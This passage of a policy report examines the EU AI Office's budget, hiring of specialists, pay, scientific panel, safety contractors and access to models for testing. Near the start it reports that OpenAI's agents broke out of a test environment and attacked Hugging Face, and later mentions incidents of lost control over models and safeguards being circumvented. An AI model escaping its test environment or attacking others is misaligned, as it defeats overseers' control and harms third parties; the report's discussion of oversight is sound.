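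In practice the old and new work will partly overlap. A specialist who tests whether ChatGPT helps users to make a weapon also learns something about the underlying model, and the Commission expects such overlaps to save effort. It also drew up the estimate in November 2025, before the revelations about Mythos and before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Commission's call that month is partly for specialists in systemic risks. Sioli could well assign more of the new staff to frontier models than the financial statement implies, but that would leave fewer people to supervise AI systems than the Commission said were needed.

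### The money

Because the AI Office has no budget of its own, its costs are spread over several lines of the EU budget. The clearest recent figures are the European Commission's estimates for the 53 Omnibus posts, in millions of euros:

| Cost | EU budget source | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 contract agents and seconded experts, with related expenses | Support spending for the Digital Europe Programme (line 02 01 30 01) | 2.642 | 6.283 |
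| Five officials, with related expenses | Administrative spending (Heading 7) | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Operating costs | Digital Europe's artificial intelligence line (02 04 03) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Total | | 4.107 | 7.748 |

The 2026 figure for contract agents and seconded experts covers only half a year. After 2027 the total rises to €8.2 million, presumably per year.

These sums overstate the cost of enlarging the Office because they include the 15 people it already employs. The Commission calls all 48 contract agents and seconded experts "additional" in a footnote, but its staffing table lists ten of them as current staff. At the Commission's rates, each of the 48 costs about €101,000 a year, and an official costs €188,000. These are costs to the budget, and the next section covers salaries. The 38 new people would cost about €3.8 million a year, plus their share of the related expenses.

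None of this money adds to the overall EU budget. For 2026 the Commission planned to move funds within Digital Europe's administrative budget. For 2027 it would take most of the money from the programme's artificial intelligence line, which pays for AI projects, so a little of the money for promoting AI would go to supervising it. The sum is less than 1 percent of the more than €1 billion a year that the Commission invests in AI research and innovation.

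A much larger figure, €46.5 million, has circulated as the budget of the whole Office. Transformer credits it to the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that had warned about the empty posts, and compares it with the £100 million UK AISI started with. But Transformer doesn't specify what period the figure covers or what it includes, and the original calculation has been hard to find.

At the Commission's rates, a staff of 145 would cost about €15 million a year if all were contract agents and about €27 million if all were officials. So €46.5 million would pay for somewhere between two and three years of the Office at its 2026 size, or for one year with much left over for studies, testing and other contracts. It looks more like a start-up sum for several years than an annual budget, so dividing it by the number of staff would probably not give an accurate yearly cost per head.

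The larger uncertainty is funding after 2027. The EU plans its spending in seven-year frameworks, and the current one ends in December 2027. The Commission hopes to recruit its 40 contract agents during that year. Their first contracts last one year, so most renewals would depend on the 2028–2034 framework, which the EU had yet to agree when the Commission published the call. The Commission warned applicants that the jobs depend on both that framework and the 2027 annual budget, and that it may "adjust, postpone or cease recruitment" in light of either.

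## How specialists are recruited and paid

Nearly all the specialists the AI Office hopes to add in 2027 will be contract agents. The Commission hires them for one year at first and can keep them for at most six. It also pays them much less than the permanent officials it is recruiting for similar work on AI.

### Applying under the July 2026 call

The European Commission is looking to fill four kinds of role. Three would be in function group IV (FG IV), the graduate level for contract agents, and the fourth, paralegal, would be one level below.

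| Profile | Level | Education | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology specialist | FG IV | No particular degree | A background in one of ten technical fields, or a mix of skills |
| Legal officer | FG IV | Master's or bachelor's degree in law | Two years with a master's, three with a bachelor's, in EU digital, competition or product safety law |
| Operations specialist | FG IV | No particular degree | A background in coordinating enforcement, managing projects or running office processes |
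| Paralegal | FG III | Post-secondary diploma in a relevant subject | Two years |

The technology and operations specialists probably need a university degree of at least three years, because the European Commission required one in its December 2024 call for lawyers at the same level. Legal officers must also have done hands-on compliance work or investigations, either for a regulator or for regulated companies.

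Every applicant must be an EU citizen, provide character references and have met any military service obligations. Applicants also need thorough knowledge of one official EU language and satisfactory knowledge of a second. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a notice for an administrative assistant in the compliance unit, defines these as levels C1 and B2 on the common European scale. English counts, so the language rule probably excludes few people other than those who speak only English.

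Applicants fill in a form from DG CONNECT and register with the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), the EU's recruitment service. The form was due by noon on 8 September 2026. EPSO runs CAST, the multiple-choice tests for contract staff. Applicants can apply before passing the tests but must pass them before the Commission can hire them.

DG CONNECT keeps the forms in a database and searches it whenever a job comes up. It may then invite the "best matches" to take the tests, attend an interview, or both. The Commission doesn't have to offer anyone a job, even someone who passes.

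The letters "RL" in the call's reference number presumably stand for reserve list. EPSO's *Open competitions for permanent staff* describes reserve lists as pools of successful candidates from which EU bodies can recruit. DG CONNECT's database is less selective, since anyone can get into it by filling in the form. The Commission plans to keep unselected applicants' forms for ten years, compared with one year under the December 2024 call, so someone who applied in 2026 could in principle still hear from the Office in the 2030s.

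According to the assistant's notice, the next step is usually a panel interview in English and possibly in a second language. The successful candidate then supplies diplomas and proof of experience, and has a medical check. The Commission sets the grade according to previous experience. New staff have a nine-month probation, which takes up three quarters of a one-year contract. The July call also applies conflict-of-interest rules to the jobs, which could affect people who still hold shares in an AI company.

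The Commission has said only that the specialists will start in 2027. It was also still recruiting an assistant whose tasks may include organising interviews and screening applications for the Office's enforcement jobs. Applications for that post closed only three weeks before the deadline for the specialist jobs. If recruitment goes at the pace the Commission planned for its first call in 2024, the first specialists would start around March 2027.

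### What technology specialists need to know

The machine learning specialists should know about large language models and AI agents, natural language processing or computer vision. The Commission also lists large-scale pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and post-training, which then shapes its behaviour. Few people outside the big AI companies have pre-trained a model at frontier scale, so the Office is competing for some of the most expensive skills in the industry.

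The Commission lists model evaluation under a separate heading, AI safety. It wants people who can run evaluations, red-team models, or study their internal workings (interpretability). Other safety specialists would work on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) or on attacks such as data poisoning (tampering with training data) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text the model reads).

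Applicants don't need all of this, and the Commission would even consider a strong software engineer whose only link to AI is a demonstrable interest in it. Experience of regulatory supervision or auditing is an advantage for all technology specialists but not a requirement. Once hired, they would design benchmarks and run evaluations themselves. They would also investigate possible infringements, sometimes jointly with national authorities.

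The first call for technology specialists, in March 2024, had stricter formal requirements. Applicants needed a master's degree in computing, engineering, science or another relevant subject and at least one year of technical work, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Experience in model evaluation helped but was not required. The Commission has also relaxed its conditions for lawyers. In December 2024 it required a master's degree and three years of work in EU digital legislation, but it has since opened the job to people with a bachelor's degree and to specialists in competition and product safety. The new requirement for hands-on compliance work suggests that the Office now needs people to run cases more than to draft guidelines.

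### How long the earlier calls took

The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds, in March and July 2024, as Transformer reported. The Commission does not appear to have published how many people applied. The only public indication of interest from applicants is for a quite different job, lead scientific adviser, which drew "dozens" of applications.

The Commission has not published how long it takes to hire someone. The timetables in its calls give a rough idea, but they are only plans. The start date for the first call comes from the University of Groningen's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office* (2024).

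| Call | Jobs | Closing date | Planned interviews | Planned start | From closing date to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Technology specialists | 27 March 2024 | Late spring to autumn 2024 | From autumn 2024 | About six months or more |
| December 2024 | Legal officers | 15 January 2025 | From early 2025 | From spring 2025 | Two to five months |
| July 2026 | All four profiles | 8 September 2026 | No date | During 2027 | Four to 16 months |

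The wait in the 2026 call is long partly because the Commission can't fill the posts until it has the money for 2027. Earlier hiring also ran late, and the Office missed its staffing target for the end of 2025.

### Four kinds of contract

The Office can take on staff in four ways, which differ in how long people may stay and who can apply.

| Type | Length | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract agent (Article 3b) | One year at first, six at most | EU citizens who pass the CAST tests |
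| Temporary agent | One to three years, with one extension of up to two | Outsiders, if no official or successful competition candidate fits the job |
| Seconded national expert | One year, extendable up to four | People on loan from national administrations |
| Permanent official | No end date | People who pass an EPSO competition, or officials who transfer from elsewhere |

Article 3b of the Conditions of Employment of Other Servants, the EU's rules for staff who are not permanent officials, lets the Commission use contract agents in specialised fields where it has too few officials. AI fits that description well. An official also costs almost twice as much as a contract agent, at the rates in the Commission's estimate for the Omnibus posts.

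A temporary agent fills a vacant official post for a time. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2025), a vacancy notice for a team leader in the compliance unit, shows how hard it is to recruit a senior outsider this way. The Commission wanted at least five years of legal expertise and four of leading people. It advertised the job at grades AD 5 to AD 12, but an outsider would normally start at AD 5. They could get AD 6 or AD 7 if labour market conditions or the needs of the job warranted it, and AD 8 only under "very exceptional circumstances". The lead scientific adviser's post, at AD 13, was an exception.

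The Office gets seconded experts through their governments. In July 2024, the European Commission (2024) asked member states for 20: six technology specialists, seven lawyers and seven policy specialists. This may be the July round that Transformer mentions. If so, up to six of the 27 technology specialists were seconded rather than recruited by the Office. The Office doesn't have to negotiate pay with seconded experts because they keep their jobs at home. But they will normally return to those jobs, and a government with few AI specialists has little reason to lend them.

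Permanent posts have been the hardest to get. According to Heinz's *What do you need to know to pass EPSO?* (2026), EPSO held no general entry-level competition for graduates between 2019 and 2026, and it blamed the repeated delays on old IT systems and problems with its testing platform. A young specialist who joined the Office in 2024 on a one-year contract therefore had no general competition to enter for a permanent job.

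A more suitable route opened on 8 September 2026, when EPSO launched a competition for permanent officials in AI and in cybersecurity at grade AD 8. Applications are due by 13 October, according to EPSO's *Apply for the ICT competition (AD8)* (2026). EPSO aims to put 240 AI specialists on the reserve list. Under the official notice, candidates need five to seven years' relevant experience, depending on the length of their degree, or nine years if the degree is in an unrelated subject. The typical duties include designing benchmarks for the capabilities and risks of models and tracking the market for general-purpose AI, which is close to the safety unit's work.

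However, the reserve list is for all the EU institutions, and many of the duties involve building and running AI tools inside an administration. The selection method is also an odd way to find people who can evaluate frontier models. EPSO tests reasoning, writing and knowledge of the field, but it ranks successful candidates only by their score on a 40-minute test of 30 multiple-choice questions about AI. There is no practical exercise, though the Office can interview people from the list before hiring them.

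### What the six-year limit does to expertise

A technology specialist recruited through the first call who started in autumn 2024 has to leave by autumn 2030 unless the Commission gives them a different kind of contract. Because the Office hired its first specialists in a short period, many will reach the limit at about the same time. The 2027 recruits would have to leave by 2033. If Abate has the contract the Commission advertised, his first term as lead scientific adviser will also end in 2030.

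Investigations can last longer than that, because the Commission can have up to ten years to impose a fine. A specialist who tests a model in 2028 could be gone by the time the provider challenges the results in court, and the Office would have to rely on other people and whatever records the specialist left to defend the tests.

The six-year limit does the most harm when it forces out the few specialists who want to stay, since they will have learned both how to test models and how to turn test results into legal evidence, which no AI company could have taught them. Many others would leave within six years anyway, and some turnover is useful because a person who has just left a developer knows its current methods better than someone who left in 2024.

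The limit results partly from the Office's legal form. The Commission states in its vacancy notices that contract agents can get indefinite contracts in "offices, agencies, delegations or representations". Despite its name, the AI Office is none of these. If the Commission had set up an agency instead, it could have offered specialists permanent jobs without an EPSO competition.

The Commission has more freedom over the length of the first contract, which is one year at the AI Office. *Project Officer, Artificial Intelligence Applied to Operations Management and Horizontal Activities* (2026), from the Commission's own science service, the Joint Research Centre, offers a first contract of three years under the same Article 3b. The job is for a specialist in Brussels who would build AI tools to help with budgets and contracts. The *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) from the European Data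 Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, offers one year at first but sets out in advance a renewal of two years and then another of three. Someone who has to give up a secure job and move to Brussels would have good reason to prefer either of these to the AI Office's terms.

### What a specialist earns

The Joint Research Centre's vacancy also gives the pay scale for new FG IV contract agents, which set basic pay at €4,449 to €6,445 a month from 1 July 2025. The Centre still used this scale in June 2026. Someone who moves to Belgium for the job normally also gets an expatriation allowance of 16 percent. The European Commission told applicants in December 2024 that EU staff pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax. Staff also pay pension and health insurance contributions.

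For the first call in March 2024, artificialintelligenceact.eu calculated the net pay of someone who moved to Brussels with a partner and no children. It was about €4,180 a month with two years' experience and about €4,670 with more than five. Based on this 12 percent difference, the more experienced person would probably now have a basic salary of around €5,000. The deductions below are estimated from the same examples, with net pay increased slightly because the pay scale has risen since.

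| Euros a month | Two years' experience | More than five years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pay | 4,449 | About 5,000 |
| Expatriation allowance, 16% | 712 | About 800 |
| Total before deductions | 5,161 | About 5,800 |
| EU tax and contributions | About −900 | About −1,050 |
| Net pay | About 4,250 | About 4,750 |

Family allowances make a big difference to take-home pay. In the 2024 example, the experienced specialist with two children under six took home about €6,170, which is €1,500 more than without children. Specialists who already live in Brussels could start soonest, but they generally don't get the expatriation allowance, so the Office pays them less than those who move there for the job.

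Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these are good salaries by most standards but don't compete with what AI experts can earn. Transformer reported that the Office's recent advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year, though the top of that range probably covers posts above FG IV. It also reported that technical staff at the top AI companies can easily get packages worth $1 million or more. At the exchange rate of the time, $1 million was about €845,000, or 12 times what the experienced specialist in the table earns in a year before deductions. Such packages usually include shares and are typical of only a few companies, so they overstate the gap for an ordinary machine learning engineer in Paris or Berlin.

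UK AISI is the closer comparison, since it is a government body and competes for many of the same people. It too pays less than the companies, but it has been able to exceed normal civil service pay, according to Transformer. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to do the same.

The Commission itself pays more under other contracts. Basic pay in the AD 8 competition starts at €8,911 a month, according to Insider's *Κομισιόν* (2026), a Greek news report. That is twice the starting salary of an FG IV contract agent. It is also nearly 80 percent more than the roughly €5,000 paid to a contract agent with more than five years' experience, who might well qualify for the competition. Even a new graduate official at AD 5 gets almost €6,000, as Heinz reported. The Commission could therefore hire more specialists as officials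 or temporary agents and pay them a good deal more without changing its scales. But most of the posts it plans under the Digital Omnibus are for contract agents.

### Why hiring has been slow

Transformer's interviewees gave five explanations in autumn 2025 for the AI Office's difficulty in hiring specialists: pay, slow procedures, the citizenship rule, pressure to balance nationalities, and the Brussels location. Comparing the Office with UK AISI helps to distinguish between these explanations. AISI began in 2023 and had around 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. AISI now says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

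Pay explains less of this difference than one might expect, because AISI can't match the companies' salaries either. Both bodies have to rely on people who will take a large pay cut. The Office has found some, including Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. Better pay would no doubt bring in more applicants, especially people choosing between the Office and another public body or a university. But a rise of 20 or 30 percent would do little to attract someone on a seven-figure package.

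The evidence that slow procedures hamper recruitment is stronger. The Commission's timetables can allow six months or more between the closing date for applications and the first day at work. Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Delays are a particular problem when hiring AI specialists, who are likely to have several offers. Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's AISI, said the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy, and AISI says its structure lets it "operate like a startup".

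Citizenship rules limit how many people can apply. The Office normally has to turn away Americans, Indians, Chinese and, since Brexit, the British, whereas AISI advertises that it can take "nearly all nationalities" for many technical roles. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, called the pool of European AI talent "very small" and said many of the best move to the United States for higher pay. The Commission can make exceptions, but after the row over Fiona Scott Morton in 2023 it is unlikely to do so often, especially for people who would investigate American companies.

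The case for national balance as a cause is weak. In its July 2026 notice for the administrative assistant, the Commission encouraged applications from 14 under-represented countries but said it would reserve no posts for any nationality and would recruit on merit. Those 14 countries make up more than half of the member states and include Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, so favouring their citizens would still leave good AI researchers to choose from. Baneth thought any pressure was an unwritten political wish. Such pressure could still slow down an appointment at the top of the Office, where nationality attracts more attention.

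Pal pointed out that European specialists who stay in Europe tend to prefer AI hubs such as London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels. This is plausible, though the effect of location is hard to separate from that of pay, since people will move to less appealing places for enough money. The Commission has not made recruitment any easier by limiting its 2026 call to Brussels, when the December 2024 call offered Luxembourg as an alternative.

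Slow procedures and the citizenship rule therefore best explain why the Office has fallen behind AISI. Pay probably matters more for keeping staff than for hiring them. At least two people moved from the Office to AISI in 2025, so they evidently weren't tired of working on AI safety in government. It isn't clear from their public posts whether they moved for the money, for London or for research with less legal work. Two departures are few for an office that had more than 125 staff, but they would be a larger share if both came from the 27 technology specialists.

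### What the Commission could change

Petropoulos and Reddel proposed in 2024 that the Office should hire people with experience at frontier companies at every level, from scientific advisers to policy officers. They noted that the British and American institutes had made such hires one of their main measures of performance. The Commission has not publicly adopted such a target. It has responded so far by relaxing the entry requirements and opening the AD 8 competition, while keeping the pay scale and the one-year contract for the specialists it is hiring for 2027.

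The Commission can't change the pay scales, the citizenship rule or the six-year limit alone, because they are set in EU staff law, which it can only propose to amend. It appears able to offer longer first contracts, since the Joint Research Centre's last three years. It also has at least some power to speed up hiring. DG CONNECT could interview people from its database throughout the year and have them sit the CAST tests early, instead of waiting for a budget decision before it starts.

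The AD 8 competition may also help with pay more widely. Under the rules in the team leader's notice, a temporary agent's starting grade follows that of a published competition in the same field. On a plain reading, the Office could now offer AD 8 to outside AI specialists more routinely, although the notice also describes that grade as exceptional. The Office would still need vacant official posts for them, and the Omnibus plan provides no new ones. A contract agent who did well in the competition and wanted to stay would face the same shortage.

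Demand for AI specialists elsewhere in the Commission may grow. On 26 October 2026, a group of outside advisers on the future of the Commission's civil service, led by former Secretary-General Catherine Day, recommended that it appoint AI officers by mid-2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). The group was concerned with the Commission's own use of AI, not its supervision of developers. If the Commission takes the advice, the AI Office will be recruiting its 40 contract agents while other departments look for people with some of the same skills.

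## Outside experts and contractors

The AI Office can supplement its own staff's expertise with that of a panel of 60 independent scientists, contractors on a €9 million programme, the Commission's research service, and government testing bodies abroad. Together they know more about frontier models than the safety unit could. But they can't take over much of the unit's work, because its staff still have to decide what to ask them and whether to believe the answers.

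### Who sits on the scientific panel

The scientific panel advises the Office on which models pose systemic risks and how to test them. The European Commission set out the panel's rules in March 2025 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*. Applications were open from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission announced the members eight and a half months later, on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel had "recently held its first meeting" when enforcement began on 2 August, according to Politis, so it had almost no time to prepare.

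The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight fields, including model evaluation, cyber offence, and methods for measuring the computing power used to train a model. The Commission had to find one to three suitable experts from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Experts from these countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel.

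All 27 EU countries have at least one member on the European Commission's list. Eleven members come from outside the favoured countries, one fewer than the rules allow. They include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Miles Brundage, an American who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024. The citizenship rule would normally prevent the Office from hiring either as staff, but the panel gives it access to them.

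The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Most members are academics. Five of them, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, are current or former members of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the University of Cambridge.

### Alerts about dangerous models

The panel's strongest power is to issue a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. Members can start work on an alert without being asked, but at least 31 of the 60 must vote for it.

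The Office can first ask for more information. Once the alert is complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to demand documents, test the model or order measures. If it does none of these, it must close the alert. If it decides to act, it must inform the AI Board, and three panel members advise the Commission on the measures.

The Commission can use most of these powers without an alert. An alert is useful mainly because it makes the Office decide quickly, although it can't make the Office act. The Office otherwise has no deadline for finishing a case.

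Getting 31 people to agree could take longer than the Office's two weeks. The panel's rules of procedure may allow votes by silence, in which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. That would help in an emergency if the panel can use it for alerts.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of models. It also discussed AI systems that help build better AI systems, and how well people can monitor what models do. The Commission's page on the panel mentioned no alert when it was updated on 5 November. The panel could still have issued one, because the regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations but doesn't expressly require it to publish alerts.

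### What panel members earn and may see

The Commission pays panel members only if it has appointed them to lead (as rapporteur) or contribute to a task that the Office has requested. Other members can claim travel expenses. Members are therefore not paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative, although this is the work in which the panel is most independent of the Office.

A rapporteur who needs confidential documents from a provider must first get the support of at least 20 members. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the documents. Within the panel, only the rapporteur and contributors get access, for a limited time, so most of the 31 members needed for an alert would have to vote without seeing the documents.

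It is also unclear whether members can get documents for an alert they start on their own. Only a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat can request them, and the Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre. The Commission also chooses who does each task, after consulting the chair. The panel can warn the Office about a model but would struggle to investigate one that the Office did not want to pursue.

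National authorities can also ask for the panel's help with their own enforcement. The Office decides which requests to accept, based partly on how much time the experts have.

### How the panel handles conflicts of interest

Panel members can't work for a provider or have a contract with one during their two-year term. Past jobs are allowed, but members must declare those from the previous five years, along with advisory roles, research funding, investments and relevant interests of close family. The Commission publishes these declarations. The secretariat looks for conflicts, and the Commission can keep a member off a particular task.

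The rule on contracts refers to the expert's own contracts, so it is weaker for people whose employers deal with AI companies. Charlotte Stix, for example, is at Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, and was the lead author of its report on preparing for loss of control (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). If an organisation like Apollo had a contract with a developer, its employees on the panel would not clearly break the rule, but they would have to declare any research support the organisation received.

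The Commission can also appoint panel members to test a model on its behalf. It must first check whether this would affect their impartiality in any panel task they are already doing, and if so, give that task to someone else. The regulation doesn't expressly stop a member who voted for an alert from later testing the same model. A provider facing a fine could argue that such a tester had already made up their mind.

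### The €9 million contracts

The Office's main source of paid outside help is a tender called "Technical Assistance for AI Safety". The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* puts its value at €9,080,000. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* notes that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme and that bids were due by 25 August 2025. The signed contracts may total less than the advertised value.

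The Commission divided the tender into six lots. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the budgets for the first four. Subtracting these from the total leaves €2.28 million for the last two.

| Lot | Subject | Budget | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors |
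| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | Not confirmed |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | Epoch AI, probably METR |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead not confirmed |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as damage to democratic processes | €2.28 million with Lot 6 | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
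| 6 | Software and cloud support for testing AI agents | See Lot 5 | Not confirmed |

The details for Lot 1 are from FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), and those for Lot 5 are from Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). The contractors for Lot 3 are less certain. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had given contracts to METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, and to EquiStamp, which stress-tests AI systems, but it linked only a third organisation, Epoch AI, to loss of control. Lot 3 is the most likely lot for METR, given its expertise, while the report about EquiStamp may refer only to its work on Lot 1.

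The contractors for the five lots on risks do much the same work. They hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and what level of risk is too high. They then build tests for that risk and adapt existing public ones. Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the new tests are private to the Commission, which matters because a developer who knows a test can train a model to do well on it. The contractors also write a standard procedure for assessing risks and brief the Office regularly on new models and incidents.

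The most useful service in an investigation is probably testing on demand. The Office can order red-teaming or an uplift study, which measures how much better people do a dangerous task with a model's help. It doesn't need a new tender for each test, which is a great advantage because the first tender took months. The Commission had opened that tender by 2 May 2025, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). It awarded the contracts late that year, and Technopolis held its first project meeting in January 2026.

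FAR.AI's work runs for three years and Technopolis's until the end of 2028, but there is little public evidence of what any contractor has delivered so far. The contractors' announcements from February 2026 describe only their plans. Some of the work may never be public, since the tests lose much of their value if developers see them.

The tender notice also does not specify what confidential material the contractors may see or how they must handle conflicts of interest, though the contracts presumably cover both. If the Commission appoints a contractor to test a model in a formal investigation, Article 92 of the AI Act requires the contractor to be independent of any provider, as panel members must be.

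### The Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre's researchers are Commission employees, so the Office can work with them without a tender, and they are already bound by staff rules on confidentiality and outside interests. The Centre helps run the panel's secretariat and hosts the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the Office can use to test models. The Commission does not appear to have published how much of the Joint Research Centre's time the Office can use.

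One product of their cooperation is a paper on how much testing the Commission can reasonably demand, which researchers from the Office and the Centre wrote together. EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. The paper turns the three steps of that legal test into criteria for model evaluations, as the European Commission (2026) explains:

- Suitability: the evaluation must provide enough information about a specific risk.
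- Necessity: there must be no less intrusive or less costly evaluation that would provide comparable information.
- Balancing: the information must be worth the burden of getting it.

If a developer disputed a Commission demand for a model's weights, it could argue that the demand fails the second step because access through a programming interface would answer the same question. To win, the Commission would have to explain what its testers could learn only from the weights, and the Centre's researchers could help with that.

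### Testing bodies abroad

The EU belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. Christoph notes that the network is developing shared approaches to evaluation methods and documentation standards, which could save the Office some of the work of developing its own. Each government presumably pays for its own part, so the Office can't order tests from the network as it can from its contractors.

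Governments can share methods fairly easily, but not evidence about a particular model. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have a confidentiality agreement with it. UK AISI is not a regulator, so it is doubtful whether the article would cover it.

UK AISI would also have reason to be careful about what it shared with the AI Office. It has no power to demand access to a model, so it depends on the goodwill of developers, who might cooperate less if its results could lead to a fine. The two bodies can still compare methods, and the Office can read AISI's published research.

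### Can outsiders replace the Office's own staff?

The Office has reasonable grounds for relying heavily on outsiders. Over three years, the contracts cost about €3 million a year, enough to pay for about 30 contract agents at the Commission's rates. The contractors' specialists don't have to pass the CAST tests, accept a contract agent's salary or move to Brussels. The Office may also need some of them, such as experts on particular pathogens, for only a few weeks a year.

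UK AISI also buys in expertise. In July 2025 it signed a contract with a partner to research and test models' cyber and autonomous abilities, after receiving 18 bids, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. That number is encouraging, though it doesn't show how many of the bidders could test a frontier model well.

But AISI has a much larger technical staff to commission and check such work. The AI Office's safety unit may have as few as 21 technical staff, so if each of the six lots took up one specialist full-time, the contracts could occupy more than a quarter of them. At some point, adding contractors would leave the unit less time for its own investigations.

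The Office has to decide for itself how much risk is too much. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation on Lot 1, can measure how much a model helps a novice with laboratory work, and has had a similar contract from the US government. But the Commission has to decide whether that much help breaches the AI Act, and its staff have to turn that decision into a question the contractor can test.

Its staff also need to be able to tell whether a result is right. Testers may find no dangerous ability in a model because the model lacks it, or because they didn't give it the right tools and instructions. Staff who have run such tests can examine the method and ask for another attempt. Without that experience, they would have to trust the contractor, or the developer if the two disagreed.

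Outside experts and contractors may also be gone by the time a case reaches court. The panel's first term ends in mid-2028 unless the Commission renews it, and the known contracts end around the end of that year. The Office may lose its own experts to the six-year limit too, but it can at least have them hand over their work to colleagues.

Independence is the hardest problem to solve with money, because few people can evaluate frontier models and many of them know each other professionally. Christoph says the pool of qualified independent evaluators is even smaller than the Office's own staff. Adam Gleave sits on the scientific panel, which advises the Office on evaluation methods, and he co-founded FAR.AI, which develops evaluations for the Office under contract. The panel's rules don't prohibit this, since FAR.AI is a non-profit research body and not a provider, but the secretariat would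 still need to keep him out of any advice about FAR.AI's own work.

SaferAI, another contractor on Lot 1, helped organise a letter in July 2026 that urged the Commission to use its new powers actively, as Soares reported. A developer's lawyers would probably bring up the letter if SaferAI's work formed part of a case against their client, although it was a general appeal and doesn't make SaferAI's research unreliable.

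Evaluators may also end up judging their own work. According to Mondaq, the Commission asked some providers in August 2026 about the independent external evaluations of their models. If a provider replied that METR had tested its model, the Office would have to use another contractor or its own specialists to judge whether the testing was good enough. For any case likely to end in a fine, the safest course would be for the Office's staff to repeat the most important tests themselves, if the Office has enough staff to do so.

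## Computing power and tools for testing models

To repeat a provider's tests, the AI Office's staff would need access to the model, a set of tests, software that lets the model act, computing power, human experts to compare the model with, a secure place to work, and colleagues who can interpret the results. The Commission has strong legal powers to get access, and it has hired contractors to build tests and software. It appears to have published nothing about how much computing power the Office can use, or about any model the Office's staff have tested.

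### Access to the model

The simplest way to test a model is to send it questions through a programming interface, as a paying customer does, but the version customers get has safeguards. These include training to refuse dangerous requests and often a separate filter that blocks them. If the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester learns that the safeguards held on that occasion, but not whether the model could explain it without them. That matters because someone may later find a way around the safeguards. To measure the most dangerous things the model can do, testers need a version without safeguards. To study what happens inside the model, they need either its weights or tools for inspecting it while it runs on the provider's servers.

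The European Commission can demand all of this under its July 2026 regulation on evaluations, and it can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. A slow connection could ruin a test. For example, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, one of the Office's contractors on loss of control, describes a benchmark that gives a model up to 72 hours for each of 68 unsolved mathematical problems. Running them one at a time could take 204 days, so testers have to run many attempts at once, and a customer's usual limits might not allow that.

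Neither the Commission nor any provider appears to have confirmed that the Office has this kind of model access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026, according to a French news report, Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. Clubic treats this as an early use of Article 55 of the AI Act, but that article sets out providers' duties. The power to test models is in Article 92, and the European Commission's annotated text of that article, *Article 92*, describes the power as belonging to the AI Office. Anthropic had also agreed in principle to give ENISA access in June, before the enforcement powers began, so ENISA probably got its access by agreement.

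The Office is considering deeper access for outside testers. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", in which independent testers would work with a company for an extended period and have much the same access as its employees. They might see models that the company uses only internally, as well as training data, usage logs and incident records. The Office is still asking basic questions, such as how long testers should stay and when a provider may delay publication of their findings.

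### Test sets and how quickly they wear out

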